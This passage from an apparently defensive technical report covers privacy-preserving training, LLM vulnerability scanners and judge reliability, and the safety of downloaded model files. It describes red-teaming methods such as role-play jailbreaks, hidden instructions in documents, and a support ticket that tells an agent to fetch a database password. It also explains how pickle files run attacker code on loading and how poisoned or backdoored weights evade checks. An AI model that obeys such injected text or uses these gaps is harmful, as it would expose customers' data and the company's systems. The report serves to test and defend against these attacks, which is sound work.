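The same limit must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the ε that measures the size of an attack. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is called DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in four ways, which *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) sets out:

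1. **Sampling.** The program picks each batch at random, so that every example has a known chance of being in it.
2. **Clipping.** It calculates a separate gradient for each example (here, the direction in which that example would move the model's weights) and shortens any that exceed a set length C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. **Noise.** It combines the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C before updating the weights. No example can contribute more than C, so the noise can hide whether any one of them was there.
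4. **Accounting.** Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the program keeps a running total of the privacy spent.

Opacus, Meta's free library for PyTorch, automates this process. *Opacus* (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers can add privacy to existing training code with as few as two extra lines. The developer chooses a privacy budget and Opacus calculates how much noise the full training run needs, as *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes for a model trained on patient records. Opacus doesn't change the stored records, so they still need to be protected with encryption and access controls. Google DeepMind's JAX-Privacy is a similar library, and *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that private training with it is often about as fast as ordinary training.

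A larger budget makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, a budget of 2 means that the attacker can never become more than 88% sure from studying the model. With a budget of 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no limit. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits, so a team that uses a large budget is relying mostly on test results rather than the mathematical guarantee.

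### How much privacy costs and what it prevents

The clearest recent evidence comes from VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, at a privacy budget of 2. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorised some.

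VaultGemma performed much worse than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 51.78% against 71.34% on ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, and 11.24% against 39.75% on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a document that appears several times in the data counts as several sequences. For the support assistant, a customer who had complained ten times would have weaker protection than one who had complained once, unless the company grouped the records by customer. The company would also probably apply differential privacy only to its own fine-tuning, which would not remove anything the downloaded model had already memorised.

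Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on the same topics, and used another model to check each claim against the original. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with a privacy budget of 16 and 31.6% with a budget of 8. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics at the strictest setting, a budget of 8. On science topics, the private models kept part of the improvement from fine-tuning.

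In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught invented facts to GPT-2, an older language model. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With a budget of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with a budget of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts. These thresholds are rough because the experiment used only five facts at each frequency. Similarly, training that stops the support assistant from learning one customer's address may also stop it from learning a delivery rule that comes up in only a few conversations. The company could put such rules in the system prompt instead.

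Private training can also fail without any obvious sign. *The DP-LoRA silent corruption* (Imran Ahamed, 2026) describes six runs that combined Opacus with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The logs looked normal and the privacy total rose as expected, but the weights never changed. The privacy guarantee held only because the model had learned nothing from the data. The runs failed because the setup steps were in the wrong order. The developer has to move the model to the graphics processor before adding LoRA and Opacus. With the steps in the right order, private training still lowered the score on a small text-writing task by about 26%, at a privacy budget of about 7. Ahamed recommends comparing a trainable weight before and after the first training step. This check takes about five lines of code and would have saved 45 hours of processor time.

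## How do scanners test language models, and can their scores be trusted?

The support assistant replies in free text, so a tester has to judge whether each reply is a security failure. Successful attacks on an image classifier are easier to count because each label is either right or wrong. A scanner judges thousands of the assistant's replies automatically. It can find weaknesses with little effort, but the percentage it reports can change greatly when the tester switches to another method of judging the replies.

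### A scan from start to finish

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, found that the four scanners they examined share the same basic design. A scan runs as follows:

1. The tester chooses attack prompts from the scanner's library, or a language model writes new ones during the scan.
2. The scanner sends the prompts to the target, often several times each, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently.
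3. It records every reply.
4. An evaluator labels each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker.
5. The scanner adds up the successes, usually for each type of attack.

A rule-based evaluator searches a model's reply for particular words or patterns. For example, OWASP's *AI security testing* pairs a request for somebody's phone number with a search for any series of digits in the reply. This rule is fast and costs almost nothing to run, but it would count a refusal that ended with the company's helpline number as a successful attack, and it would miss a phone number written out in words.

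A model-based evaluator, often called a judge, is a second language model that reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attack worked. It can take context into account, but it costs more to run and may misapply its instructions.

### Choosing a scanner

NVIDIA maintains garak, a scanner with a large collection of ready-made tests. *garak* (2024) compares it to Nmap, which finds computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. In garak, "probes" send prompts and "detectors" analyse the replies. Other components connect garak to the target or alter the prompts before they are sent, for example by translating them. In 2024 most of the prompts were fixed, but garak now also has adaptive probes. Fixed prompts are useful for comparing several base models at the design stage, or for a broad check before deployment.

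With Microsoft's PyRIT, testers build their own tests by choosing a target, "converters" that reword or encode the prompts, and "scorers" that judge the replies. PyRIT can also attack a target over several turns. One language model writes a message to the target, reads the reply and adjusts its next message, while a scorer determines whether the attack has succeeded or should continue.

*PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's red team had used the software in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says that testing at this scale helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs. Brokman and colleagues found that using PyRIT takes considerable skill in writing prompts, so it best suits specialists who are testing a nearly finished system.

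Kaplan and colleagues note that promptfoo generates attacks to match a developer's description of an application. For the support assistant, these might include attempts to get a refund above the permitted amount. The company can run the tests every time someone changes the code or the system prompt, so promptfoo is most useful during development.

Giskard also tailors its tests to the application, using one language model to write requirements and another to write attacks that might break them. This helps a small team with one unusual product, but a badly written requirement can make a good reply count as a failure.

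One of CyberSecEval's tests for unsafe code gives the model the ten lines before a known security flaw and checks whether the model reproduces the flaw. A company would use CyberSecEval for a coding assistant rather than a customer-service one.

The differences between these tools are shrinking. For example, Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes PyRIT tests modelled on some of garak's probes.

### The attack success rate

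Scanners usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that the evaluator counts as successful. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is an attack prompt and yᵢ is the model's reply to it. The evaluator E gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and Σ adds up the results. The score therefore depends on the evaluator as well as on the model.

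Suppose a scanner records 100 replies from the support assistant. Evaluator A marks 40 of them as successful attacks, and evaluator B marks 12, including 10 that A also marked. A alone marks 30 and B alone marks 2, so they disagree on 32 replies. The assistant's attack success rate for the same replies is therefore 40% or 12%, depending on the evaluator.

The totals can also hide disagreement. If A and B each marked 12 of the 100 replies but had none in common, both would report 12% while disagreeing on 24 replies. A team checking whether its evaluator works has to compare the labels on individual replies.

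### What happened when researchers changed the evaluator

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu carried out this comparison on garak 0.13.2. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They tested each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category in each run, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They used settings that minimized variation in the models' replies.

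About 82% of garak's built-in evaluators used rules. Erez and colleagues had these evaluators label the replies, then gave the same replies to Grok 4.1, a language model, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

To find out which labels were better, the team had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories. It had to consider the goal of the attack and the content of the reply before deciding, and it did not see the earlier labels. Garak's evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies and Grok 4.1 agreed on 89%. The results varied widely between categories:

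| What the test tries to do | garak's evaluators: agreement with GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1: agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Make it write malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Make it drop its rules by playing a character | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Draw it into controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Make it obey instructions hidden in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
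| Make it repeat training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Garak's evaluators were wrong almost every time on false claims. They did much better on instructions hidden in documents, which are a greater danger to the support assistant. The rules did better than Grok 4.1 in four categories, including the repetition of training data. Neither did well on controversial topics, which may mean the test doesn't clearly define success.

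To fix this, the team finds the categories in which evaluators disagree and replaces only the evaluators that do worse than the alternative. Replacing the first few raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82% and added $0.15 to a scan that had cost between $14 and $15. Replacing them all cost an extra $5.25 and gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly below the 89.9% from replacing 17. A majority vote among three language models scored 88.1%, so paying for extra judges did not improve accuracy.

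Erez and colleagues calculated that the reported success rates could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. The margin for each category equals the share of replies on which Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. By that method, the 59.5% agreement on controversial topics would imply a larger margin of about 40 points. These margins are worst cases, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. But they reflect only disagreement between the two language models, and garak's own evaluators were sometimes much further off.

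All of these accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels being correct. To check the labels, the first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted the reply as a successful attack and the author did not.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it relies on one person who knew the purpose of the study. If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of all the replies and every error favoured Grok 4.1 over garak's evaluators, Grok's true accuracy would be 82%, only slightly above garak's 79%.

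The exact figures may not apply to the current version of garak, which had reached a pre-release of version 0.17.2 by October 2026. Its developers now measure the accuracy of some detectors themselves. An example file in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* covers 38 detectors as of January 2026, but others have no such measurements.

### The same problem in 2024

Researchers had reported unreliable evaluators two years earlier. Brokman and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, tested garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval on four models with about 5,000 attack prompts. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found that the scanners misjudged up to 37% of successful attacks. The results for jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-4o show how little a single success rate means:

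| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Evaluator's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

Each scanner used its own prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. Even so, a manager who saw only the Giskard result would have a very different impression of GPT-4o from one who saw only garak's.

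Some of the errors were simple. One evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had offered to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because it required a colon that the reply did not contain. One language model used as an evaluator identified part of a reply as harmful but passed the reply because another part contained a refusal.

PyRIT, which used language models as evaluators, was the most reliable of the four scanners overall. All four versions date from 2024, so the comparison is more useful as a record of typical errors than as a guide to choosing a scanner now.

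### Language models as judges

Scanners that use a language model instead of rules to judge replies still need human checks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised judges with human labels on 6,642 replies, most of which came from models under attack. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. One judge correctly labelled 45% of a Llama model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a Gemma model's.

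That is far lower than the 89% for Grok 4.1, but the replies were harder to judge. The researchers asked people to label only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the many easily recognised refusals in an ordinary scan. The low accuracy therefore applies to replies like those a scanner lists as successes, not to a whole scan. Staff should read a sample of the listed successes before reporting the total.

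A judge's mistakes can make some attacks look more successful than they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack sends a request in up to 10,000 slightly altered forms and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. Each extra attempt increases the chance that the judge will flag a harmless reply by mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the most successful attack, but it had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for these false alarms.

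Agreement between judges does not guarantee accuracy either. For several of the harmful requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. They may make the same errors because they were trained on similar data, in which case adding another judge of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

### Comparing one score with another

The company will want to compare scores, either between two base models or before and after a fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how an evaluator's errors can distort such a comparison. On average, the reported rate is:

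reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true success rate is α. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

In one example, attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the evaluator labels 80% of replies correctly for both. Yet the measured attack success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This can happen if the evaluator catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

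The same formula shows why a good fix may look disappointing. Suppose the evaluator catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. If the company's fix cuts the true success rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate falls from 13.5% to about 5.9%. The fix has stopped nine out of ten attacks that used to succeed, but the reported rate has fallen by little more than half because about 85% of the remaining "successes" are false alarms.

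The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 attempts per request and scored 89%, while the other had one attempt and scored 31%. Because the number of attempts differed, these scores do not show which method is better.

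They also sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that makes replies more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Even if an evaluator labeled every reply to such requests correctly, the score would be weak evidence about security.

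Garak now reports both the ordinary success rate, which is the share of replies that are successful attacks, and hit@k, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If one of five replies to a prompt is a successful attack, the ordinary rate is 20%, but an attacker who can try five times gets through. Garak's *Reporting* page therefore recommends hit@k. This measure is closer to the real risk for a chat window that customers can use all day.

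### What a clean scan shows

Red teaming can serve as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". If the scanner gets the support assistant to reveal another customer's address and a staff member confirms it, the weakness exists, whatever the overall success rate. A scan with no successes cannot prove that the weakness is absent.

If 100 independent attempts fail, the true success rate of that kind of attack could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts. This calculation assumes that the evaluator judges every attempt correctly, and it covers only attacks like the ones in the test.

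A "pass" can also sound broader than it is. Garak's *reading the results* explains a sample result in which GPT-2, an older language model, passes a profanity test on all 20 replies. The test checked the replies against a list of animal-related profanity, so the result does not rule out other kinds of swearing.

Garak's developers say in its *FAQ* that its results are not scientifically valid, and they warn against comparing scores from different probes. Newer versions add a margin of uncertainty to many results. The margin allows for a detector's errors if the developers have measured its accuracy. Otherwise, garak calculates the margin as if the detector were perfect.

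Garak also grades a target against a group of recent models. An average grade means the target did about as well as the others, which may not be good enough for a system that can issue refunds.

OWASP recommends testing the whole system with the same model version, prompts, permissions and filters customers will use. A scan of the model alone could report an attack that a guardrail would have blocked. OWASP also advises repeating the scan regularly and including harmless requests, to check that new protections have not made the assistant refuse them. Testers should assume that attackers also know the public attack prompts.

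### Testing an agent

Because the support assistant can act on customers' accounts, the tester needs to check what it did as well as what it wrote. For example, OWASP suggests testing it with a support ticket that contains a hidden instruction to fetch a database password. The evaluator then checks whether the assistant called the password tool and whether any tool sent data outside the company.

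Checking actions avoids some of the problems with judging text. The payment system's records show whether the assistant requested a refund above its limit, so nobody has to interpret a reply. The evaluator still needs a correct list of forbidden actions, which depends on the application. A refund that is normal for one company may be a serious failure at another. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer type of scan that lets testers account for such differences.

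Attackers also have more places to target. OWASP advises separate tests for customers' messages, order notes, retrieved documents and the output of other tools. It recommends testing long conversations as well as single messages, because an assistant that resists an attack in the first message may give in by the tenth.

Some of the most useful tests leave out the language model. A tester can send an excessive refund request straight to the payment system and see whether the system rejects it. If the only limit on refunds is a sentence in the system prompt, a prompt injection may override it. The tester can also use one customer's credentials to request another's records from the customer database. OWASP counts it as a failure if the database returns them, even if the model then does not repeat them.

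If staff have to approve large refunds, the tester should check whether urgent wording or a flood of requests leads them to approve a refund they would normally refuse. A library of fixed prompts cannot test this well. Some newer products use AI agents to plan the attacks. For instance, Giskard's *Release Notes* for November 2026 announce audits in which such agents explore how a system behaves, identify its likely risks and then attack it.

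OWASP advises testers to decide in advance which parts of the system they will cover, and to report how often each attack worked instead of a single pass or fail. They should also list everything they did not test. For example, if nobody tried hiding an instruction in the order notes, the report should list that gap as a finding.

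## How can a team tell that a model file is safe to load?

A scanner that sends prompts to a model can test it only after somebody has loaded it. By then, any code hidden in the file may already have run, so the company with the support assistant needs to check its downloaded model file before loading it.

### Why opening a model can run code

Pickle, the Python format that many developers use for their models, stores instructions for rebuilding a model as well as the model's numbers. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe how Python carries out these instructions one at a time. For one layer of a neural network, they might be:

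1. Import the function that builds a table of weights.
2. Fetch the numbers that belong in the table.
3. Call the function with those numbers.
4. Attach the finished table to the model.

Pickle places almost no limit on which functions a file can import and call. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it during loading, before the model receives a prompt. The attacker's code then has the same access as the program that opened the file. On the company's training server, that could include the customer records and the database password.

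Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Some stole credentials, and others opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. Python's documentation warns that pickle data from an untrusted source can run arbitrary code, as Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond F1*.

Pickle is still common despite the warning. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories (folders that hold a model and its accompanying files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. People downloaded the repositories with pickle files about 2.1 billion times a month. Most of these downloads were from repositories that also offered a safer format, so many users may never have opened the pickle version. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million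 downloads a month.

Newer models seem to use pickle less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference between the two percentages does not measure a decline, because the earlier one includes old models that remain popular. The earlier study also relied on file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked many of the suspected files to see whether they really used pickle.

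There are four main defences, and they answer different questions about a file:

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only format | The file holds numbers and descriptions of them, with no instructions to run | The numbers may still contain a backdoor |
| Restricted loader | The loader refuses to call any function that is not on an approved list | It rejects some harmless models |
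| Model-file scanner | The program searches the file for suspicious function calls before anyone loads it | It misses some malicious files and flags many harmless ones |
| Signature | The user checks who published the file and whether it has changed | A harmful model can have a valid signature |

### Formats that hold only weights

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use a format that cannot store instructions. Hugging Face released one, called safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a short description of each table of weights, including its name and size, and the rest is numbers. The loading program reads the numbers into memory and calls no functions specified by the file. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and note that independent auditors have examined it.

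Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that Safetensors, previously one company's project, moved to the foundation in April 2026. The foundation also hosts PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks. Like Safetensors, GGUF, a format often used to run language models on personal computers, stores data rather than instructions.

The company could refuse to load pickle files. This would barely limit its choice of base model, since the developers of leading open-weight models such as Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 publish them as safetensors. But Kellas and colleagues found that people who fine-tune these models sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings. Publishers also keep old pickle copies next to the new files. A rule about formats therefore has to cover every file in the repository, including any Python code.

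Some models are harder to convert because they contain custom objects as well as tables of weights. If an older image-recognition model exists only as a pickle file, the team needs a safer way to open it.

### Loaders that permit only approved calls

PyTorch has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions that ordinary PyTorch models need. The setting `weights_only=True` turns it on and has been the default since version 2.6.

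Kellas and colleagues checked how many popular models this loader would refuse. They managed to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most downloaded repositories that contained only pickle models. In 219 of those 1,426 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

A user can add functions to the list, but has to decide which ones are safe. Some developers turn off the protection instead. Flair, a library for analysing text, turned it off so that its own models would load. Anyone who opened a flair model in the usual way lost the protection, perhaps without knowing it.

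PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, reads each library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model from that library would need. It then makes two lists for the library. A file can import anything on the first list but call only the functions on the second. For most of the 16 libraries in the study, the first list had more than 750 entries and the second had 61. If a file imports something that isn't on the first list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and stops the program only if the program tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it refers to an unexpected function that it never needs.

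The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. They counted a harmless model as loaded only if it also gave the same answer to a test input as it did after ordinary loading. They compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer:

| Tool | Malicious models missed, out of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, out of 252 |
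|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Its results varied widely between libraries. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, while PyTorch's loader accepted none of them, but it loaded only 15 of 51 models from YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. Many of the YOLOv11 models failed because they referred to the same functions by inconsistent names.

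One of the 84 models labelled malicious may have been harmless. Qin and colleagues examined it by hand, ran it in an isolated environment and concluded that it was mislabelled. If they are right, one of PickleBall's successes was a false alarm, which hardly changes the result.

PickleBall increased loading time by an average of about 2.6% compared with a version of pickle written in Python. The slowdown in normal use could be larger, because the optimised version written in C is faster. PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to make the lists for a library, but only has to repeat this when the library changes. A greater obstacle is that the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

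### When the safeguard has a flaw

PyTorch's restricted loader stopped every malicious file in that test, but in April 2025 an official advisory described a flaw that let a file run an attacker's code even with the restricted loader turned on. Ji'an Zhou discovered the flaw, which is numbered CVE-2025-32434. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates it as critical, and OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

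The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, in which users had to choose the restricted loader themselves. The documentation described this loader as safe, so people who had followed the security advice were also at risk. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

Zhou later found a second flaw. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and might then run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. Neither advisory mentions an attack on a real user, so both are evidence of vulnerabilities rather than incidents.

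A restricted loader is still much safer than an unrestricted one, provided the team keeps PyTorch up to date. If the team has to open an unfamiliar pickle file, it can do so in an isolated container with no passwords, customer data or internet connection, so that an undiscovered flaw in the loader would give an attacker access to very little. The team can then save the weights as safetensors and use only the new file on its servers.

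### Why scanners raise so many false alarms

*PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes model-file scanners as the most widely deployed protection for pickle models. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, runs several scanners and shows their warnings on its website.

Most scanners work from lists of function names. ModelScan looks mainly for forbidden functions, while Fickling flags anything outside a short list of approved ones. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. Qin and colleagues compared the three with DITTO, a scanner of their own, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models:

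| Scanner | Models it could scan | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns leave out models that the scanner could not read, some of which were malicious, so PickleScan's 0% does not mean that it caught all 92. Attackers who know how a scanner works can also design files to evade it.

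Fickling's default settings flagged almost every model, so its warnings carried almost no information. PickleScan's false alarm rate was lower, at 28.7%, but would still be hard to work with. If a company checked 10,000 files and 10 were malicious, PickleScan would flag about 2,867 harmless files. Even if it also caught all 10 malicious ones, only about one warning in 288 would be real. Staff who investigate dozens of false alarms may start to ignore its warnings.

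The false alarms arise because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Python's `getattr`, for example, looks up part of an object by name. YOLO model files use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker could use it as one step towards running a command. A scanner that checks only the function's name cannot distinguish these uses.

Hugging Face's warnings have the same weakness. Qin and colleagues found valid scan results for 8,859 recent pickle files, of which Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models.

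DITTO tries to work out what a file would do with each function. It follows the loading instructions without running the dangerous ones, picks out the suspicious steps and uses a language model to judge whether they look like normal loading. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners.

DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model judges the files, as do those of scanners that test chatbots. DITTO normally uses a DeepSeek model. When Qin and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it classified every file correctly. They also built the benchmark themselves and included attacks they had designed while studying the weaknesses of other scanners, so DITTO might score lower on an independent test.

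A scanner can also fail to reach any verdict. Lan and colleagues, at eBay, made a set of artificial files and sorted them into 135 labelled groups, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 groups. All 67 verdicts were correct, so a report of ModelScan's accuracy alone would have shown a perfect score, even though it did not finish analysing 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A team that automates its checks should therefore block a file when the scan is incomplete, as well as when the scanner finds a threat.

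In that study, a third scanner, ModelAudit, detected all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Running ModelScan and Fickling alongside it removed none of the false alarms. Many of the harmless files used custom loading code that a strict scanner might reasonably flag, so these rates may not apply to ordinary downloads.

### How model signing works

A scanner looks for signs of harm in a file, while a signature lets the user check where the file came from. Someone who breaks into a model-sharing site could replace a good safetensors file with one that contains a backdoor. The new file would load without running any code, and a pickle scanner would find nothing wrong with it. If the original publisher had signed the model, a user who checked the signature would notice the change.

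OpenSSF's model-signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025. It follows the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The tool can use a company's existing keys or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the process works as follows:

1. The publisher runs the tool on the folder that contains the model. The tool calculates a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if even one byte of the file changes.
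2. The tool puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher proves its identity by logging in through an existing account, such as a work account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity for a short time.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the key. One signature therefore covers the weights, the settings and every other file on the list.
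5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a record that outsiders can inspect.
6. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then recalculates the hash of each file and compares the results with the manifest.

The certificate expires quickly because a long-lived signing key can leak, and whoever obtains it can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. Users can still verify the model years later because the log shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a company can also monitor the log for models that an insider has signed without permission.

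Users have to specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with the attacker's own account. A check for any valid signature would accept that model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends verifying a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it. If a company checked only the download, an intruder could later alter the file on the company's server without triggering a warning.

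### What a signature leaves out

A signature confirms that users received the model the publisher released, but that model may still be poisoned if an attacker corrupted the training data before it was signed. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Signing also does not hide the weights, so a publisher who wants to keep stored weights secret needs to encrypt them.

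Publishers can sign other claims along with the hashes, such as which dataset they used or how the model scored on a test. The signature shows who made a claim, so users can stop trusting a publisher who signs false ones, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. Developers of the OpenSSF tool are working on signatures for datasets, according to SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025). These would reveal changes made after signing but not data that was already poisoned.

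A signature protects only the files that the publisher signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters the templates and settings supplied with a model, and notes that publishers often leave these files unsigned. Signing the whole release and verifying it before use prevents the attack. The OpenSSF tool is designed to do both, but a team could still be exposed if it downloads a template from somewhere else.

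Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The signature on the original does not cover this copy, because it is a different file, often from a different publisher. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature does not prove that the copy is a faithful conversion of the original.

A team could check a converted model file by repeating the conversion and comparing the results byte for byte. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized GGUF models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, and in particular none fully described the software environment. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of the 198.

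Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories. They failed using only the published information, but reproduced seven exactly after working out two missing settings. Publishers could therefore make many quantized models checkable by recording a few more details. For now, the company could avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and quantizing it itself.

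Some publishers already sign their models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users have been slower to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification at download is still a manual step, although one available tool can add it automatically to certain server systems. Signing eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model only for users who verify the signature, although CoSAI writes that it eliminates this risk completely.

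### From lists of ingredients to evidence

Even a team that checks every file may not know what went into its models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. If a public dataset turned out to be poisoned, the team could search its lists to see whether its support assistant, or the base model it was built on, depended on that data.

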